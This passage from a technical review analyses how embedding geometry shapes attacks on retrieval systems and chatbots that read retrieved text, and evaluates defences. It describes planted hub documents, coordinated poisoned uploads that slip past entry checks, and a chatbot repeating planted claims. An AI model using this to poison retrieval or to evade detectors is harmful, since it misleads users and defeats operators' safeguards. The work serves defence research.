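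Since the unedited sentence is one of the allowed versions, the loss also keeps clean sentences near their old vectors, so their average cosine stays roughly constant. When two characters were changed, retrieval recall (the share of correct items found) was about 10 points higher than with the ordinary encoder. This shows that a model can become more robust to edits while its embeddings stay in a narrow cone. However, the test covered only small changes to captions that preserve their meaning, and an attacker who can write any string has much more freedom.

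The choice of loss also affects sensitivity. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration (2025)* compared the embeddings of clean and manipulated inputs before and after adversarial training. Training usually brought them closer together, but a contrastive loss pushed them further apart for some kinds of data, such as audio. This problem was not visible in the accuracy on clean inputs, which was still good.

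Tamber and colleagues have released their code and models, so researchers could measure the mechanism in text retrievers without training anything new. For both the ordinary and the combined model, they could compute the average cosine between pairs of queries, pairs of documents and query-document pairs, as Li and colleagues did for documents alone. The skewness of neighbour counts on MS MARCO would show whether natural hubs had become rarer. To measure local sensitivity, they could make the same random edits to the same passages for each model and record how far each vector moves and how much closer it gets to the centroid of the test queries.

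The most informative step would be to run both of Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacks, the one that plants centroids and the one that has to find text, on the two models. This comparison, which could also explain GTE's zeros, would show whether training had changed the geometry or only made suitable text harder to find.

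## Defences that leave the model unchanged

An operator who can't retrain the embedding model can change how the system compares vectors or keep suspicious documents out of the results. In tests, subtracting the average vector stopped most of the Black-Hole Attack but also replaced 23 to 41% of ordinary search results. Filters have been good at finding documents that many unrelated queries retrieve, but much worse at finding those aimed at one subject or query.

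### Normalising, centring and whitening

The simplest defence is to scale every vector to length 1. The dot product and Euclidean distance then rank documents exactly as cosine similarity does. This stops attacks that rely on long vectors but only weakens those that use the centroid. When Li, Zhou and colleagues attacked Contriever, their planted vectors filled 97% of the top-ten places on MS MARCO under Euclidean distance and 80% under cosine similarity.

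Centring subtracts the collection's average vector $\mu$ before the scaling:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\|x - \mu\|}.$$

In the idealised space from the theory, $\mu$ is the part that all texts share, so centring leaves only each text's residual. A document planted on the shared direction then has a cosine of 0 with every query. For an attack on all queries at $r = 0.74$, the threshold below which the planted document outranks genuine ones falls from 0.46 to 0. For an attack on one concept it falls only from 0.63 to 0.55, because centring doesn't remove what the queries about that concept have in common.

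Whitening also evens out the variance by rotating the centred vectors onto their principal axes and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This raises IsoScore to 1, but it magnifies directions that carry little variance and may be mostly noise.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested centring and three other hubness-reduction methods against their attack. Z-score normalisation gives each coordinate a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, like whitening but without the rotation. The noHub method tries to spread the vectors evenly over the sphere while keeping similar ones together. TCPR instead changes the query, removing its component in the direction of the centroid of its nearest documents.

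In the table, "planted" is the percentage of top-ten places that planted vectors filled. "Kept" is the percentage of the original top-ten results that stayed in the top ten after the change, without an attack.

| Method | HotpotQA, planted | HotpotQA, kept | MS MARCO, planted | MS MARCO, kept | NQ, planted | NQ, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 83.2 | 100 |
| Z-score | 83.1 | 85.8 | 65.4 | 89.7 | 68.7 | 87.5 |
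| Centring | 1.7 | 58.7 | 12.3 | 76.7 | 10.0 | 66.8 |
| noHub | 0.7 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 47.3 | 10.4 |
| TCPR | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

TCPR stopped the attack but ruined the search, because it removes the query's component towards its nearest documents. Those are usually the documents the user wants, and that component is most of what makes them match. Spreading the vectors evenly with noHub damaged the search almost as much, and on NQ the planted vectors still took nearly half the places in the results.

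Centring was the best compromise, but its effect on retrieval quality is hard to judge because "kept" measures agreement with the original ranking, not relevance. Some of the replacement documents may have been just as useful, which a relevance measure such as nDCG@10 would help show.

Centring also works better than the idealised example predicts. The attack placed its vectors at the centres of 100 clusters, where they should have kept much of their advantage within each cluster. The difference may come from the small amount of random noise the attack adds to each planted vector. Centring shortens the vectors near the middle, so the same noise turns them further from their targets. Li, Zhou and colleagues don't report an attack recalculated for the centred space, which might do considerably better.

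The weak result for z-score normalisation is odd, since that method also subtracts the mean. The search may have compared the new vectors by distance without first scaling them to length 1. Subtracting the mean would then have left all the distances unchanged, because it shifts every point by the same vector.

### Rescaling scores to the neighbourhood

Another kind of hubness reduction leaves the vectors alone and corrects the scores for centrality, much as NeighborRetr does during training. Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this kind, querybank normalisation, against their image hubs. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and computes

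$$\text{score}(q,d) = \frac{e^{\beta \cos(q,d)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta \cos(b,d)}},$$

where $b$ runs over the stored queries most similar to item $d$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The method applies this formula only if the item that would rank first also ranks high for some of the stored queries.

Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.31 with the user's query, and a hub has 0.39. The photograph's cosines with the three queries in the bank are 0.30, 0.05 and 0, while the hub's are 0.39, 0.40 and 0.38. With $\beta = 10$, the photograph scores 22.2/22.7, or 0.98, and the hub scores 49.4/148.7, or 0.33, so the photograph now ranks first.

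The correction depends on the bank containing queries that the hub attracts. If the hub attracts only queries about one subject and the bank has few of them, the denominator stays small and the hub stays ahead in the ranking. The results on MS COCO follow this pattern.

| Hub's target | First place, no defence (%) | First place, with rescaling (%) | Top ten, no defence (%) | Top ten, with rescaling (%) |
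|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| Captions with one word | 28.6 | 22.9 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
| One cluster of captions | 100.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

The percentages for the targeted hubs refer to the captions those hubs targeted. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned any of the hubs to evade the defence.

Rescaling slightly improved ordinary search because it also demotes natural hubs. Without an attack, the correct photograph came first for 49.9% of captions with rescaling and 48.4% without it. The main drawback is the computation required, since the system has to recalculate the corrections whenever someone adds an item. If it does so only occasionally, a new hub isn't demoted until the next update. With a variant more than 100 times as fast, the general hubs returned to the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

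Another option is to replace cosine similarity. In the June 2026 comparison of 19 embedding models mentioned earlier, other measures worked better when a few directions held most of the variance. Some compare the rank order of the coordinates, and others use L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. The average relative gain was about 20%. Cosine still worked best when the variance was well spread, as in most models fine-tuned for search.

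That finding concerns accuracy, and the comparison included no attacks. The space would also still have a centre under a new distance measure. Under L1 distance, the point with the smallest average distance to a set of vectors is their coordinate-by-coordinate median, which an attacker could use much as they use the centroid now.

### Scanning a collection for planted documents

Geometry can also help an operator find and remove planted documents. The norm filter described earlier misses any passage whose vector has an ordinary length. Xian, Zhang and colleagues studied passages that consist of a likely medical question followed by the attacker's message (*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, 2024). Neither the norm nor plain Euclidean distance could separate these passages from genuine textbook text.

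A distance fitted to the distribution of the data could detect adversarial passages, and Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection with this approach. The best-known such distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which equals Euclidean distance after whitening. An operator can therefore use whitening to spot unusual documents without changing the search itself. The passages in the study may have stood out mainly because they began with questions, so detection might be harder in a collection full of genuine questions and answers.

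Other filters look for hubs directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues sampled about 1% of the stored vectors, found each one's nearest neighbours and counted how often every stored vector appeared among these neighbours. They removed any vector that appeared more than twice as often as the median, which they calculated only from vectors that appeared at least once. The share of top-ten places held by planted vectors fell to 1% on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, but only to 32% on NQ. The researchers think NQ has more natural hubs, which hide the planted ones.

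On clean collections, the filter deleted about 0.1% of the vectors and left more than 99% of the top-ten results in place, losing far fewer results than centring. However, it requires an extra search through the whole collection, which takes a lot of computation when the collection is very large.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (February 2026) describes Cisco's tool, which scores each document by combining several signals: how far its retrieval count lies above the median, how many unrelated groups of queries retrieve it, and whether it keeps its rank when the queries change slightly. An analyst then reviews the highest-scoring documents. When ten hubs were planted among about 5,000 images, nine were among the ten highest scores and all ten were in the top twenty.

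Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. One test included ten such hubs and 15 harmless items that many queries retrieved. The harmless items took all ten places on the review list, so the analyst would have found none of the attacks. The tool found every attack when it scanned only queries about the targeted subject, but an operator would have to run such a scan for each subject an attacker might choose.

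The researchers also scanned a million MS MARCO passages without planted hubs. Every passage scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the small test collections had scored 13 to 17. A document's score depends on the collection around it, so the gap might be different if someone planted hubs among the million passages. The tool's developers leave attacks designed to evade it for future work.

### Checking documents on entry

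A periodic scan leaves planted documents in place until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, propose checking each document before it enters the collection. The operator keeps $M$ test queries, called sentinels, and computes

$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\cos(d, q_j) > \tau_j\right],$$

where $\tau_j$ is the score of the tenth-best document for sentinel $q_j$. The result is the share of sentinels whose top ten the new document would enter. Pathak and Sharma used 5,571 sentinels and set the limit so that 99% of ordinary documents passed. At that limit, the check holds back a document that would reach the top ten for more than about four sentinels.

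Pathak and Sharma argue in their June 2026 paper that one check for hubs across the whole collection is enough. The Cisco results suggest adding a separate check for each subject, but this caught no more of the planted hubs on any of five embedding models. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to anisotropy. When the vectors for all subjects lie in one cone, a vector that moves closer to queries about its own subject also moves closer to queries about other subjects.

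To avoid this, their attack penalised closeness to other subjects. Hubs that reached 59% of their subject's queries also reached 6.6% of all sentinels, and the check detected all of these hubs. It missed most hubs only when the penalty was so strong that they reached 7% of their own subject's queries. When the hubs were HotFlip text instead of freely placed vectors, the check detected 91% of them on average.

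These results conflict less with Cisco's than they seem to. Cisco's tool also gave the targeted hubs high scores, but missed them because harmless documents with even higher scores filled the review list. Pathak and Sharma hold back every document that scores above a fixed limit, however many there are. Their check also flagged 86% of the natural hubs, the 1% of genuine documents that queries retrieved most often, so someone would have to decide whether to trust the source of each.

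"Enough" also means only that separate checks add nothing, so hubs can still go undetected. On E5-large, which had the narrowest cone of the five models, both kinds of check missed 42% of the hubs aimed at one subject. Both could also miss a hub in an isolated subject with few sentinels, such as research on COVID-19.

### Many unremarkable documents

Two months later, the same researchers tested the check against an attack that the June paper had excluded (*Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma, 2026). The attacker wants to control the results for one known query and uploads ten documents close to it. Each document reaches too few sentinels to fail the check, but together they took nearly all of the top ten results in a collection of 100,000 documents. When the researchers wrote such documents as ordinary, fluent text, a chatbot repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted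 questions.

Pathak and Sharma then added checks on whole batches, looking for documents that resemble one another or reach the same sentinels. The attacker adjusted the batch and still held 4.5 of the ten places on average. Stricter limits didn't help, even when the researchers allowed false alarms on 10% of legitimate uploads.

They argue that no check on entry can do much better. Let $A$ be the distribution of attack batches and $B$ that of legitimate ones. For any test that sees only the uploaded vectors and the sentinels,

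$$\text{share of attacks caught} - \text{false alarm rate} \le \text{TV}(A,B).$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The inequality holds for any two distributions, so the argument depends on how similar attacks and legitimate uploads are.

Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier to tell attacks from legitimate uploads, using thousands of document batches embedded with BGE-large. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a random attack above a random legitimate batch, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 1.00 when the legitimate batches were real documents from the collection, including those on niche subjects. It fell to 0.46 only when the researchers simulated legitimate uploads on a subject new to the collection, by moving the vectors of real documents to the kind of location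 the attack used.

The classifier couldn't tell an attack from a simulated niche upload, though it easily recognised real niche documents. Whether real new uploads would have embeddings close to those of the attacks is unknown. The classifier's failure also doesn't prove that the distributions are the same, because a better classifier might separate them. The result is a strong reason not to rely on entry checks, but it falls short of the impossibility proof that the paper's title suggests.

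### When an even spread helps the attacker

The August paper also complicates the claim that isotropy protects a retriever. Pathak and Sharma found that the basic check would admit a single document placed exactly on the target query's vector 50.6% of the time in a collection on finance and medicine, and 89.9% of the time in a general web collection. Under the full set of checks, the attacker still held 7.8 of ten places in the web collection, compared with 4.5 in the finance and medicine collection. The researchers attribute the difference to the web collection being more isotropic.

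Their explanation is plausible. When all embeddings lie in a cone, an adversarial document near one query is also near many others, which makes it easier to detect. In a more isotropic space, it has few neighbours and looks like an ordinary specialist text. But the collections also differ in the range of subjects they cover, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of isotropy.

The results are less clear-cut across five models. Pathak and Sharma rebuilt the sentinels and limits for each model, so the figures for BGE-large differ from those above. The last column shows how many top-ten places the attacker held with all the checks in use.

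| Model | Average cosine between queries | Single documents admitted (%) | Places held, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.061 | 61 | 8.3 |
| BGE-base | 0.364 | 74 | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 0.416 | 69 | 8.8 |
| GTE-large | 0.719 | 78 | 7.6 |
| E5-large | 0.740 | 9 | 9.3 |

Neither measure of vulnerability correlates with the width of the embedding cone. E5-large and GTE-large have almost the same average cosine similarity, yet 9% of single documents passed the check on one and 78% on the other. Coordinated uploads filled most of the top ten results on every model.

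The cone hypothesis doesn't cover documents aimed at one known query, so these results don't contradict it. But an even spread of embeddings can make an attack on all queries harder while making an attack on one query harder to notice. An operator therefore can't treat a low average cosine similarity as general protection.

### Tight groups among the results

Some evidence of an attack appears only when people search. Pathak and Sharma tested a monitor that looks for recently added documents that only one query retrieves. It caught all 300 of their attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. In the test, several queries retrieved each legitimate new document, so the monitor might have flagged a legitimate document that interested only one user. They also expect the signal to weaken when the targeted question is popular or the attacker adapts to the monitor.

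Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, look at the retrieved passages themselves. Their filter, CoordGuard, needs no record of other searches. It gives each pair of passages $p_i$ and $p_j$ the weight

$$W_{ij} = \cos(p_i, p_j)\,\min\{\cos(q, p_i), \cos(q, p_j)\},$$

which is high only if the passages resemble each other and both match the query. The filter links pairs whose weight is unusually high for that query, scores the resulting groups by similarity, relevance and size, and removes the top group before the chatbot reads the results.

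In the main test, the attacker planted three passages with the same false claim, and the chatbot read the top five results. On NQ questions where at least one planted passage reached the top five, the chatbot gave the attacker's answer 57.6% of the time. CoordGuard cut this rate to 16.7%. Removing the same number of passages at random left the rate at nearly 50%, so CoordGuard's choice of which passages to remove mattered.

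When there was no attack, the filter reduced the chatbot's share of correct answers from 32.8% to 19.2%. The chatbot got 15.5% right with no documents at all, so the filter removed most of the benefit of searching. Several legitimate passages about the same fact also form a tight group, and the filter removed something from about 90% of clean result lists. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, and the attack's success rate still fell from 73.5% to 30.9%.

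A milder version acts only on groups that score higher than most groups in clean searches. When it used Contriever's embeddings for the comparison, 31.5% of answers on NQ were correct, but the attack still succeeded 33.1% of the time. An operator can move between these settings but can't avoid the trade-off, because the scores of clean and poisoned result lists overlap. The AUC for telling them apart was between 0.66 and 0.74 across seven embedding models.

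CoordGuard was weakest against a single planted passage, which can't form a group on its own. In a test that varied only the number of planted passages, the attack succeeded 21.3% of the time with one, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. Li, Guo and Xu also tried attacks that chose among candidate passages to lower the group's score, and these raised the success rate to at most 23%. They didn't test an attacker who optimises against the whole system. The filter also wouldn't recover the right answer if every retrieved passage were planted, since removing them would leave the chatbot with nothing to read.

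### A second embedding space

Adversarial passages tuned on one model usually fail on another, so a second model might help detect them. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter based partly on this idea. The filter takes the top 50 results from Contriever, re-embeds them with MiniLM, groups them into three clusters and keeps only the largest. A separate text filter removes passages that open with the words of the query, and an optional check uses a language model to test whether each passage contradicts information the model learned in training.

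Munir and colleagues found no significant difference in the attack's success between clustering in a second embedding space, MiniLM's, and clustering with Contriever's own vectors. Over 100 questions per dataset, the attack succeeded 32% of the time with MiniLM and 33% with Contriever on NQ, and 44% and 53% on HotpotQA. Most of the protection came from the text filter, which cut the success rate to 3% on NQ and 8% on HotpotQA when the planted passages began with the query, but missed passages that began with a paraphrase of it.

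With so few questions, the test could have missed a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the HotpotQA difference runs from about 5 points worse with the second model to 23 points better. The second model was also unlikely to help against this attack, because the passages opened with a fluent paraphrase of the query, which any good embedding model places near the query. HotFlip strings would be a fairer test, since they exploit one model's weaknesses. Clustering with MiniLM did reduce the success of a HotFlip attack on NQ from about 74% to 57%, but without the same test using Contriever's vectors, it isn't clear that using a second model caused the reduction.
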